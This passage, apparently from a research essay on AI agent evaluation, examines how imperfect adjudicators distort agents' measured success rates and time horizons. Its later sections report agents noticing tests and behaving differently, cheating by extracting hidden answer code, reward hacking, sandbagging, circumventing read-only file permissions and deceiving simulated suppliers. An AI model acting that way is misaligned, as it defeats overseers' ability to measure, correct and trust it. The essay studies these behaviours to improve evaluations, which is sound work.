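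The difference *s* − *f* measures how well the adjudicator tells working actions from failing ones. If it passes both at the same rate, the formula divides by zero and the rulings provide no information about the agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable well before that point, because a small difference magnifies any error in the estimates of *s* and *f*.

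### Why evaluators seldom know the error rates

To measure *s* and *f*, an evaluator needs actions whose real outcomes are known, but a sandbox is designed to prevent real outcomes. The 40 requests sent to consenting wholesalers in the earlier example would provide some of these actions. The simulator accepted 10 of the 12 requests that the wholesalers accepted and 10 of the 28 that they refused, so *s* is about 0.83 and *f* is about 0.36.

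When the simulator then accepted 55% of 1,000 new requests, subtracting its 20-point excess gave an estimate of 35%, while the formula gave 40%. Subtraction assumes a constant excess, while the formula assumes constant *s* and *f*. If the new requests are better, the simulator has fewer bad ones to accept by mistake, so its excess shrinks. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But in Fiedler's simulations, a method closer to subtraction worked better with poor judges. Twelve accepted requests are also too few to estimate *s* reliably.

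Checking only the recorded failures can make a capability estimate less accurate, because false passes go uncorrected. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Most of the errors came from scripts that rejected valid answers, and others came from impossible tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. They point out that an audit of recorded failures can't estimate false passes.

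The shop's lenient adjudicator would do about as well in such an audit, since roughly 14% of the requests it refused would have worked. An evaluator who checked only those refusals would conclude that the adjudicator was too harsh and raise a capability estimate that was already too high.

Evaluators can sometimes expose false passes by testing an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which such agents passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and another in which broken checks made a benchmark understate agents' performance by 28%. Such grading errors seem to be common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found problems with how 7 of the 10 benchmarks it assessed determined success. Rulings about absent people are presumably harder to get right than grades for finished files.

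### Six rulings in a row

The shop succeeds only if all six outside parties cooperate. Suppose each cooperates with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the agent gets one attempt at each step, and the adjudicator's errors are also independent. The true success rate is then 0.7^6, or 11.8%.

The lenient adjudicator's rulings give an overall success rate of 0.755 to the sixth power, or 18.5%, and the strict one's give 3.6%. The lenient adjudicator's error of 5.5 percentage points in each step's pass rate overstates the agent's overall success by more than half, and the two estimates differ by a factor of five.

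The lenient adjudicator correctly passes all six actions in only 8.6% of runs, so more than half of the successes it reports contain at least one false pass. Most of the strict adjudicator's reported successes are genuine, but it misses about three-quarters of the runs that would really have succeeded.

An adjudicator can report the correct total even when some of its rulings are wrong. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.233, it would report the true 11.8%, but nearly half of the successes it reported would be false.

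Correcting for these errors takes a lot of data. Suppose the evaluator learns the real outcomes of 200 requests, 140 of which worked, and runs enough simulations to know *q* almost exactly. Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula then gives the lenient adjudicator's corrected *p* a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points. Over six steps, the shop's success rate could be between 6.5% and 20%, a range that includes the uncorrected 18.5%.

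### When the steps affect one another

An adjudicator may be unusually lenient for a whole run, for example because a simulator has settled into a cheerful tone. Suppose that in half the runs the lenient adjudicator passes every working action and 60% of failing ones, and that in the other half it passes 90% of working actions and no failing ones. Its average error rates are the same as before, but the measured success rate rises from 18.5% to 26.3%, because clustering errors in the same runs makes six passes in a row more likely.

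Real outsiders' decisions may also be correlated. For example, the marketplace and the payment firm might both check for a company registration number. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the true success rate for the whole task would be 70% if the same shops passed every step, but could be zero if different shops failed at different steps.

Evidence from software tasks suggests that it is also a poor assumption that agents' errors are independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, while a reasoning model's error rate stayed relatively stable. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found no evidence in public data that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. But that finding assumes that results on short tasks indicate how agents perform early in long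 ones, and this assumption failed in a controlled test.

Retries complicate the calculation further. If the agent can try each step twice, the result depends on whether a real outsider would reconsider.

| | True success | Lenient adjudicator | Strict adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 11.8% | 18.5% | 3.6% |
| Two attempts, outsider decides afresh | 56.8% | 69.0% | 30.3% |
| Two attempts, outsider would repeat the same answer | 11.8% | 38.0% | 11.9% |

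In the bottom row, the second attempt achieves nothing in the real world, but it gives the adjudicator another chance to pass a bad request by mistake. The strict adjudicator's estimate is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. A third attempt would raise it to 16.0%, so an agent that keeps retrying can make even a strict adjudicator's estimate too high.

Real tasks probably fall between the bottom two rows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

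The agent may also learn from a ruling. Suppose a supplier's refusal prompts the agent to add a registered address to its emails, which raises its chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8 on a second try with the supplier and at each of the five later steps. With one retry allowed at the supplier, true success is 19.6%. If the adjudicator granted credit to everyone but ruled perfectly afterwards, the estimate would be only 16.8%, because no agent would learn to add the address. The false passes lower the estimate in this case, and the correction formula can't fix it because the ruling has changed *p* itself.

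### What a tenth of failures does to a time horizon

Many forecasts of AI progress use METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, measure length by how long a skilled human takes. They fit a curve in which each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

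Measured 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of 1.39 and a 50% chance has log-odds of zero, so the log-odds fall by about 0.6 with each doubling of task length.

If an adjudicator passes every success and also a tenth of failures, its measured success rate is *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate. The measured rate reaches 50% when the true rate is only 44.4%. The log-odds of 44.4% are −0.22, which is a shift of 0.37 doublings at a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The reported horizon is therefore about 1.3 times the true one, so a true horizon of one hour would appear as 78 minutes.

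If the adjudicator instead marks a tenth of successes as failures but no failures as successes, the 50% horizon shrinks by the same factor of 1.3. The 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2, because the agent needs a true success rate of 89% to get a measured rate of 80%. No agent could have a 95% horizon, because its measured rate could not exceed 90%.

How far an error moves the horizon depends as much on the slope of the success curve as on the size of the error. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) illustrates that the same small rise in success lengthens the horizon much more on a shallow curve than on a steep one. With a slope of 0.3, the factor of 1.3 would be nearly 1.7. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so errors should move horizons furthest in that range.

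These calculations read the horizon directly from the distorted curve. Fitting a new curve to the distorted results can move the horizon in the opposite direction from what one would expect. To check its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. By the same logic, an adjudicator that wrongly fails a strong agent on easy tasks can lengthen its reported horizon.

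METR uses software to score its standard tasks, rather than ruling on what absent people would do. The tasks are self-contained, and thresholds convert continuous scores into passes and failures. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs. More recently, METR has added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

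Changing who decides can shift a horizon by a factor much larger than 1.3. METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes by AI agents, most of which had passed a benchmark's automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are imprecise because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths. The agents also could not revise their work after a rejection, which human developers normally can.

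The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 in its main comparison. This is the correction formula with *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0, so it assumes the maintainers never accepted a change they should have refused.

### Ruling every dispute both ways

An evaluator who doesn't know *s* and *f* can still bound the success rate by scoring the runs twice, first with every disputed action ruled against the agent, then with every disputed action ruled in its favour. If a share *a* of runs succeeds under the first scoring and a further share *d* succeeds only under the second, the true rate lies between *a* and *a* + *d*, provided the undisputed rulings are right.

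For the shop, suppose experts agree that 65% of actions at each step would work and 25% would fail, but can't agree about the other 10%. If the six steps are independent, the overall success rate is between 7.5% (0.65⁶) and 17.8% (0.75⁶).

The evaluator has to continue a run past a disputed refusal to see what the agent does next, or else assume for the upper limit that every later step would have worked. The limits can also fail if a favourable ruling hurts the agent later, as when easy credit kept the agent from learning to add an address. The evaluator would then have to try different combinations of rulings, and a run with ten disputes would have 1,024 combinations.

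METR's June 2026 estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

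### Which error costs more

Many people would consider an underestimate of capability worse than an overestimate when deciding whether a model is safe to release, because an unnecessary delay does less harm than releasing a dangerous model. If a wrong release would do nine times as much harm as a wrong delay, the developer should delay whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. On this reasoning, the upper limit of the capability estimate deserves most of the attention.

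But a wide enough range would put every model over the threshold. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, rather than a 270-hour horizon, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, and concluded that it did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. An evaluator could also build caution into the rulings by passing every doubtful action, but the effect would multiply over six steps, and readers of the final figure couldn't tell how much caution had gone into it. It makes more sense to keep the rulings as accurate as possible and set the decision threshold lower.

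Overestimating an AI system's capability is more dangerous than underestimating it when the system is itself the safeguard. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an agent that handled customers' transactions. As a rough illustration, if such a judge never raised a false alarm and reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate would be 50%. If it reported none, that would be very weak evidence about the true rate.

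For a ranking, the direction of the error matters less than whether it is the same for every agent. If the adjudicator passes the same share *s* of working requests and the same share *f* of failing requests for every agent, the order stays right as long as *s* is greater than *f*, although the gaps shrink. Unequal errors can reverse the order. Suppose 70% of agent A's requests would work and 65% of agent B's, and the adjudicator passes 95% of both agents' working requests. If it also passes 10% of A's failing requests and 30% of B's, it will score A at 69.5% and B at 72.3%.

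Fiedler found a similar reversal with real data. On biology questions, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, meaning the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Applying one model's error rates to both could produce a confident result favoring the wrong model. A buyer choosing between the two would need separate calibration data for each, which removes much of the saving from using an AI judge.

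A constant error can have little effect on a forecast. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth of horizons than in any single model's horizon, because errors tend to affect all models together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about errors in the human completion times. These errors could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

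If wrong rulings made every horizon 1.3 times too long, a forecast would predict each milestone a little over a third of a doubling time too early, or about two and a half months at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured. An error as large as the gap between the automated tests and the maintainers would shift each date by about a year and a half.

Underestimates also do harm in forecasting, because they leave people less time to prepare. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). An evaluator who had shortened the earlier estimates to avoid hype would have made such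 a forecast worse.

An error that grows over time is harder to detect because it looks like progress. If each new generation of agents writes emails that are better at winning over a simulated supplier but no better at winning over a real one, *f* rises with every release and the forecast overestimates how fast capabilities will improve. In the maintainers' reviews, acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated scores, which suggests the gap may be widening. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that led the field at release.

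## Whether agents behave differently when the consequences are simulated

Correcting a success rate for the adjudicator's errors works only if the agent would have sent the same requests to real suppliers. Simulation can change the requests in three ways. The agent may detect that the supplier isn't real and write a different email. It may learn to write requests that the adjudicator accepts but a real supplier might not. Or it may change its plans in response to a reply that no real supplier would have sent.

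### Noticing that the world is false

Models can usually tell a test from real use when someone asks them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for records of agents at work.

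These scores depend partly on which model produced the transcripts. Every model that Li and colleagues checked for this rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than other models' transcripts. A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked.

Models seldom say when they suspect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open-weight models. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of suspicion. The internal signal also barely predicted which prompts the models would comment on. An evaluator who searches the logs for the word "test" could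 therefore miss most cases in which a model's internal activity marks a prompt as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 37 open models, in which different measures of awareness were barely correlated.

Small details can reveal to agents that they are in a simulation. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. In early trials, they recognised the simulation from clues such as sensor clocks that started at zero and two readings with the same timestamp. The researchers switched to calendar dates, made the clock advance with every tool call and gave the sensors realistic names. In the 672 runs they then analysed, no agent claimed to be in a simulation. The researchers acknowledge that this only shows a change in what the agents wrote, and that the agents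 may not have believed the habitat was real.

Hiding the evaluator's identity can also be difficult. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent exploring one of its sandboxes inferred that it was being evaluated and by whom. AISI warns that removing more detail from the sandbox may not help, because an empty environment can also suggest a test.

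Agents also sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites AISI's incident report, in which agents on the real internet explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people. An agent's suspicion biases the estimate only to the extent that the sandbox makes it more suspicious of simulated suppliers than it is of real ones.

### What changes when a model suspects a test

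The effect of suspecting a test seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sent 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, 500 times each. They chose the requests that most often made the model mention a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning showed no suspicion, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its capabilities, and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety.

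Some of this gap comes from the requests themselves, since a request for bomb-making instructions may prompt both a refusal and the thought of a safety test. When each request counts equally, the three rates are 38.8%, 48.7% and 73.6%, so a large gap remains. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning to check for a causal effect. The model's willingness to comply changed, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it rose or fell.

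Other causal experiments have produced conflicting results. Knecht and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Heidari and colleagues, found that stated suspicion of being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to break rules covertly. The models and tasks differ, so these results may all be right. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

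### Making the simulated replies more convincing

A more direct approach is to make the simulation more realistic and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) did this in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, using Petri, Anthropic's tool for having one language model test another. The testing model plays the user and writes what the tools return. Five scenarios tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat when the user asked it to fix some code without touching the tests, one of which was impossible to pass.

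In the basic version, the testing model made up the whole environment. In the improved version, it could use instructions, tool descriptions and code from real projects. A judge then saw each simulated session next to a real one and had to pick the real one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated session about half the time. It picked the simulated session in 4.6% of comparisons with the basic version and 32.8% with the improved one. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating, however, didn't change significantly.

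This is weak evidence that realism matters less than evaluators fear. With 50 sessions in each condition, the experiment would have missed a real rise in cheating from 40% to 60% about half the time. The improved sessions also failed to fool the judge in two-thirds of comparisons, and, as Kissane and colleagues point out, a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. When they repeated the experiment with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, it cheated slightly more in the realistic version, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

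Real code and tools don't help much if the story is suspicious. In another scenario, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. Using real code and tools alone left the share of fooled comparisons near zero, rewriting the story alone raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. A request for thirty days' credit is ordinary business, so the shop should be easier to disguise than a shutdown or a phishing attack.

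In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) made their simulations more convincing by starting from real work. They cut 100 public coding sessions partway through and had a language model write the next user messages and tool results. A judge compared 90 of the continued sessions with other real ones and picked the continued sessions as real 42% of the time. The original sessions were picked only 43% of the time, so the simulated part had hardly made them less convincing. Scenarios invented from scratch were picked 29% of the time.

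Across all 900 of Lim and Neo's runs, no model stated that it was in a test, though five raised the possibility. One was Kimi K3, which wrote that an identifier the simulator had made up looked like a "fake mocked value". The realism figures come from only ten original sessions, and the same model wrote the simulated replies and judged them. Lim and Neo's comparison with invented scenarios measured realism but not behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the more convincing version changed how the agents acted.

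### Learning what the adjudicator rewards

An agent can also exploit a simulation without doubting that its consequences matter, as people have done in wargames. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer playing NAVTAG, a computer game for training in naval warfare. Turns usually lasted two minutes but shortened to 30 seconds when missiles were on their way. The officer kept his radars off, which would have made his ships harder to find, until he saw the turns get shorter. Then he switched the radars on and shot at the missiles.

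The program's timing gave the officer a warning that no real captain would get, even if every ruling on the missiles was correct. A simulated shop could have the same flaw. If a script sends the payment firm's routine replies instantly, but a language model takes ten seconds to write the replies about anything suspicious, an agent that can see the clock could learn to move its money whenever a reply is slow.

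Weuve and colleagues borrow a classification of players from the game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. Dedicated players accept the spirit of the game and try unusually hard. Unsportsmanlike players want to win so much that they ignore unwritten rules of fair play, but they keep to the written ones. Cheats break the written rules in secret. The NAVTAG officer doesn't seem to have broken a written rule, and either a dedicated or an unsportsmanlike player might have used his trick. (There are also spoilsports, who refuse to accept the game at all. The models that noticed AISI's simulation in RepliBench and refused to continue come close to this.)

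In the shop, a dedicated agent might rewrite its letter to the wholesaler ten times. An unsportsmanlike agent might notice that the simulated wholesaler agrees to anything that mentions a deposit, and promise deposits it can't pay. A cheat would open the file that contains the wholesaler's private aims. Evaluators can forbid access to the file and check the logs for it, as METR did when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code. False promises are harder to detect because they look like ordinary negotiation.

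Weuve and colleagues say outright cheating is rare in professional military games. It is a bigger problem with AI agents. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models had a weak tendency to exploit flaws in their tasks more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect varied widely in size between models. Anthropic says that reward hacking, or earning a high score in ways the designers didn't intend, becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance. Recognising a test can also make cheating easier, and Li and colleagues cite cases of models using that knowledge to cheat.

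A lenient simulator can reward poor work even if the agent isn't trying to exploit it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives an example based on a real user who wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. Two agents attempted the job for a simulation of this user, and the image tool failed for both. One delivered files anyway and the other delivered only prompts for making the images, yet the simulated user was about equally pleased with both. A real customer who needed a logo would presumably have complained about receiving only prompts.

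The agent may learn to exploit such a weakness before the test. Training it on similar simulated customers may teach it that prompts are good enough. An engineer could accidentally produce the same behavior by adjusting the agent's instructions until the simulated shop makes more money. In both cases, the agent might exploit the simulator from the first email without noticing that it is a simulator.

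### Following one false refusal

Suppose the agent has £1,000 and emails the wholesaler to ask for 50 lamps at £40 each, offering to pay a quarter of the £2,000 up front and the rest within thirty days. A real wholesaler would have agreed. The simulator refuses on day three on the grounds that the email has no company registration number, although the number is in the second paragraph.

If the agent decides that the wholesaler doesn't want its business, it may give up on credit. It buys 20 lamps for £800 in cash, which leaves £200 for photographs and advertising, instead of the £500 it would have had after paying the deposit. If the lamps sell for £70 each, it can make at most £600 on this order before other costs, instead of £1,500. By day twelve it has sold out and has to wait a week for more. It pays cash for the next order too, because it has concluded that nobody gives credit to new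 shops.

An evaluator could trace the smaller order to the refusal, but the agent's change of strategy is harder to spot, because once the agent stops asking for credit there are no more credit rulings to check. Someone who checked every ruling after day three might find them all correct and conclude that the agent was too timid to ask for credit.

The agent might instead treat the refusal as a malfunction, since the number was in the email. It could send the same email five more times, or try to place the order through the wholesaler's website without the owner's approval. The evaluator might then mark the agent down for being pushy or dishonest.

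Lim and Neo's experiment shows that an agent's conduct can depend heavily on how it interprets an obstacle. In one scenario, coding agents needed to change a file that the simulated system reported as read-only. Each of the three models tried to get around this in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, often describing it as fixing a fault. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried this, and Kimi K3 tried it in 13 runs. So if a simulated supplier's refusal reads like a computer error, an agent may ignore it even though it would have respected a clear refusal.

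A mismatch can also make players distrust everything they are told. Rubel's essay on wargames describes a large game in which computers gave the commanders a shared map. The umpires fell behind, so some enemy units stayed on the map after a text message had reported them destroyed. The commanders noticed and stopped trusting the map altogether. An analyst who didn't know the reason could have concluded that commanders don't like shared maps. A shop agent might similarly stop relying on the wholesaler's stock figures if the simulator confirmed an order without updating them. It might waste days checking every delivery, or decide that the whole shop was a test.

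### Willingness or ability

One could accept all this evidence about suspicion and still trust most capability estimates. Suspecting a test may make a model less willing to explain how to build a bomb, but learning that a wholesaler is simulated shouldn't make it worse at writing letters. Zhuang and Aranguri's results fit this view. The refusal rate was 8 percentage points higher when a model suspected a capability test than when it suspected no test, and 45 points higher when it suspected a safety test. Heidari and colleagues also describe a benchmark on which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

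These studies mostly measured what models were willing to do, so they can't show that ability stays the same. A success rate also combines willingness and ability. If an agent could persuade 70% of suppliers but didn't try in a fifth of its runs, it would score 56%, the same as a less persuasive agent that always tried. An open refusal would appear in the log, but an agent that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) might send an unpersuasive letter that looks like its best effort.

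To separate willingness from ability, an evaluator could keep the task the same and add signs of a simulation, such as a clock that starts at zero, to a random half of the runs. Credit managers would judge all the letters without knowing which group they came from. The evaluator would also record whether the agent sent a letter and how long it worked on it. Only afterwards would the evaluator ask whether the agent had suspected a test, since asking earlier would alert it to the possibility. Detecting a fall in success from 70% to 60% would take about 350 runs in each group.

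If suspicious agents sent fewer letters but the letters were just as good, the agents were probably less willing to send them, although they might have skipped the hardest cases. If the letters were worse, the evaluator could tell a new group of agents that this was a test and that they should do their best. If the new group's letters were as good as the unsuspecting agents', the suspicious agents had probably made less effort. If the new group's letters were still worse, the agents might lack some ability in that setting, or they might be ignoring the instruction.

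Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity could try to directly change how strongly it suspects a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. But this can also change what kind of test the model suspects, which could itself affect its behaviour. When Zhuang and Aranguri used the same method to make Qwen3-32B more suspicious, the share of its suspicions that were only about safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%.

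A cleaner comparison would use a harmless task and a harmful one that need similar skills. The agent could write one letter asking a wholesaler for credit and another trying to trick a role player into revealing a password. If signs of a simulation made only the second letter worse, a general loss of persuasive ability couldn't explain it. If both letters got worse, the evaluator would have to doubt the shop's results too.

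## What evaluators should record and report about their rulings

An evaluator who doubts the shop's results has to check the individual rulings, which is possible only if someone recorded them. Epstein complains that a typical evaluation describes the tested AI at length but its judge in one sentence, and proposes a standard paragraph explaining how the judging worked. Wargamers have put more effort into catching bad rulings during a game.

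### A statement about the judge

Epstein calls the paragraph an adjudication statement. It has eight items, and Epstein filled it in for the experiment on AI judges.

| Item | What to report | Epstein's own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How the judge rules, how far it may depart from the rubric, and whether it may abstain | Four methods; only the panel could answer "not sure" |
| Judge | Exact version, provider, settings and the software that calls it | Versions and temperature not recorded |
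| Rubric | Full text, and the order of the items | Text available on request |
| Agreement | How often judges agree, or how many rulings change with another company's model | Results of swapping judges |
| Judge's share | Share of the score or of its variance | Variance figures |
| Human audit | Who checked, how many rulings, how often they disagreed | None yet |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | A count for every headline finding | 190, 76, 15 and 11 |
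| Noise floor | Share of rulings that change on a second run | 2.9–6.1% semi-rigid, 13.5–15.9% free |

The gaps in the right-hand column show that even a critic of poor reporting can easily forget to log a setting. As a result, nobody can rerun the experiment and be certain that the judges are the same. Evaluators have to start recording these details before the first run, but only the noise floor requires extra rulings.

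The judge's share of the variance can understate how much the judge matters. In the experiment, the choice of judge explained only 1.0% of the variation in actions' chances of success, even though swapping judges changed many individual outcomes. Opus was more generous than Gemini under free adjudication and less generous under semi-rigid adjudication, so the differences partly cancelled out. The 1.0% also excludes the judges' own inconsistency.

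The statement also omits information that matters for sandboxes. AISI could fill in all eight items for a cyber range, with a noise floor of zero, and never mention that the range has no security team. An evaluator who rules on consequences also needs to report which outsiders were missing and what the agent was told about each result.

### Letting rules settle what they can

Epstein also proposes splitting the score. A program keeps a ledger of everything it can check, such as whether the agent kept its commitments and stayed within its limits, and a judge scores the rest. The evaluator then states how much of the score the judge controls. If the judge controls 15 points out of 100, a new judge can move the total by at most 15. Epstein notes that a change of that size can still decide which of two close systems ranks higher, or whether one passes a threshold.

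This works well for grading, but rulings made during a run can also affect points that the program awards. Suppose the shop's score gives 45 points for a working website, 15 for the judged letter to the supplier and 40 for sales, which the program counts exactly. If the supplier refuses credit, so the agent never gets any stock, the agent loses the 40 points for sales as well as the 15 for the letter. The judge's actual share is then up to 55 points. An evaluator should include in the judge's share every point that an earlier ruling could have changed.

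Epstein also suggests that, before any run, the evaluator show that the agent could have reached a different outcome. This would take only a few minutes. For the shop, the evaluator could give the adjudicator one excellent letter and one hopeless one. If the simulated supplier refuses both, the evaluator can't use its refusals to judge the agent's persuasiveness.

### What the wargame handbooks add

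The *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2023) covers games about changing what people believe and do. It acknowledges that expert judgement on such questions tends to be opaque and inconsistent, and that nobody has yet developed rules trusted enough to replace it. Evaluators have much the same problem when they rule on how an agent's actions affect a supplier's trust. The handbook's remedies include recording the reasons for rulings, stating how confident the adjudicators are, having a team of critics challenge the rulings, and rotating adjudicators between games. It also asks game staff to collect data on the adjudicators as rigorously as on the players.

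Recording reasons seems the easiest of these to adopt. Weuve and colleagues recommend that umpires remedy hand waves by writing down the main assumptions behind each assessment. The *Influence Wargaming Handbook* also lists questions for an expert playing an adversary: how the expert perceives the action, what responses are available, which factors matter, and which response the expert chooses and why. A credit manager who answered these questions about the agent's email would give readers something specific to dispute.

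Critics are most useful before the agent receives the result, because the run then continues from it. They also need some independence from whoever is running the test. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, wants rulings to be quick, consistent and transparent. Its wargaming handbook advises game directors against also adjudicating, but then tells adjudicators to work out complicated decisions with the director. The British handbook goes further and makes the game controller responsible for arbitrating outcomes so that they "support the game's objectives". After Millennium Challenge, this looks risky. If an evaluator has this power, the log should include each use of it and the ruling it replaced.

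Rotation is harder to apply to AI judges. Rotating human umpires prevents one person's views from shaping every game. Epstein's equivalent for AI is to report both the judge's name and the software that calls it, which is useful but doesn't change the judge. An evaluator could assign different runs to different judge models, but unless every agent faced the same mix, one could score higher because its judges were more lenient.

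Confidence statements don't transfer well to AI judges either. Epstein's AI judges never reported low confidence, so their statements did little to separate safe rulings from doubtful ones. The British handbook also recommends using several methods of adjudication and checking whether they agree, but AI judges can agree because they share the same errors. In Epstein's benchmark on Australian clinical policy, eight AI systems got one question wrong, and an AI auditor agreed with them rather than with the policy document. The auditor should therefore be someone who can consult a source outside the models, such as a wholesaler's records.

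Downes-Martin and colleagues called for an independent review board with the power to examine everything from a game's objectives to its adjudication and analysis. They cite three risk factors present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects their experiments to repeat exactly. They add that these don't prove anyone has cheated. A company that tests its own agent on simulated suppliers could easily have all three risk factors.

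Evaluators can also learn from the U.S. Naval War College, where adjudicators write a plan before the game and staff survey the adjudicators' experience as well as the players'. An evaluator could similarly report, for example, that the five people who ruled on credit averaged 12 years in the trade.

Most of this is practitioners' advice, and there is little evidence on whether it improves rulings. Epstein adapted eleven wargaming practices for AI evaluation and tested six of them at least partly. Two of the six, the panel's spread and the option of answering "not sure", did not help in the experiment.

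### What readers can reconstruct today

Evaluators already disclose some of this, but how much varies. AISI listed qualifications alongside its December 2026 results for Zero Energy, including that nobody responded to the attacks. But readers can't infer from 12 successes in 12 runs how the model would fare if analysts responded within four hours. For that, they need to know when each run set off its first serious alert and how far the agent had got four hours later.

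METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example of how to report a disputed decision. METR used three different rules to score the runs that involved cheating, so readers could see how much the choice of rule changed the estimate. A reader who preferred another rule, such as failing a run only if the cheating affected its result, would need a classification of each run.

Andon Labs' September 2026 results for its simulated vending business give average balances and describe how some models deceived suppliers. Readers can't tell from the averages alone how much of the money came from deception, or what a model would have earned if the suppliers had retaliated harder. To answer those questions, they need the suppliers' replies and the sums at stake in each one.

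In all three cases, readers can learn the general conditions of the test from the published summary, but they need records of individual rulings to apply their own view of how outsiders behave.

### One complete ruling record

The record below covers the request for credit that the panel of five credit managers considered earlier. The later events are invented.

| Field | Entry |
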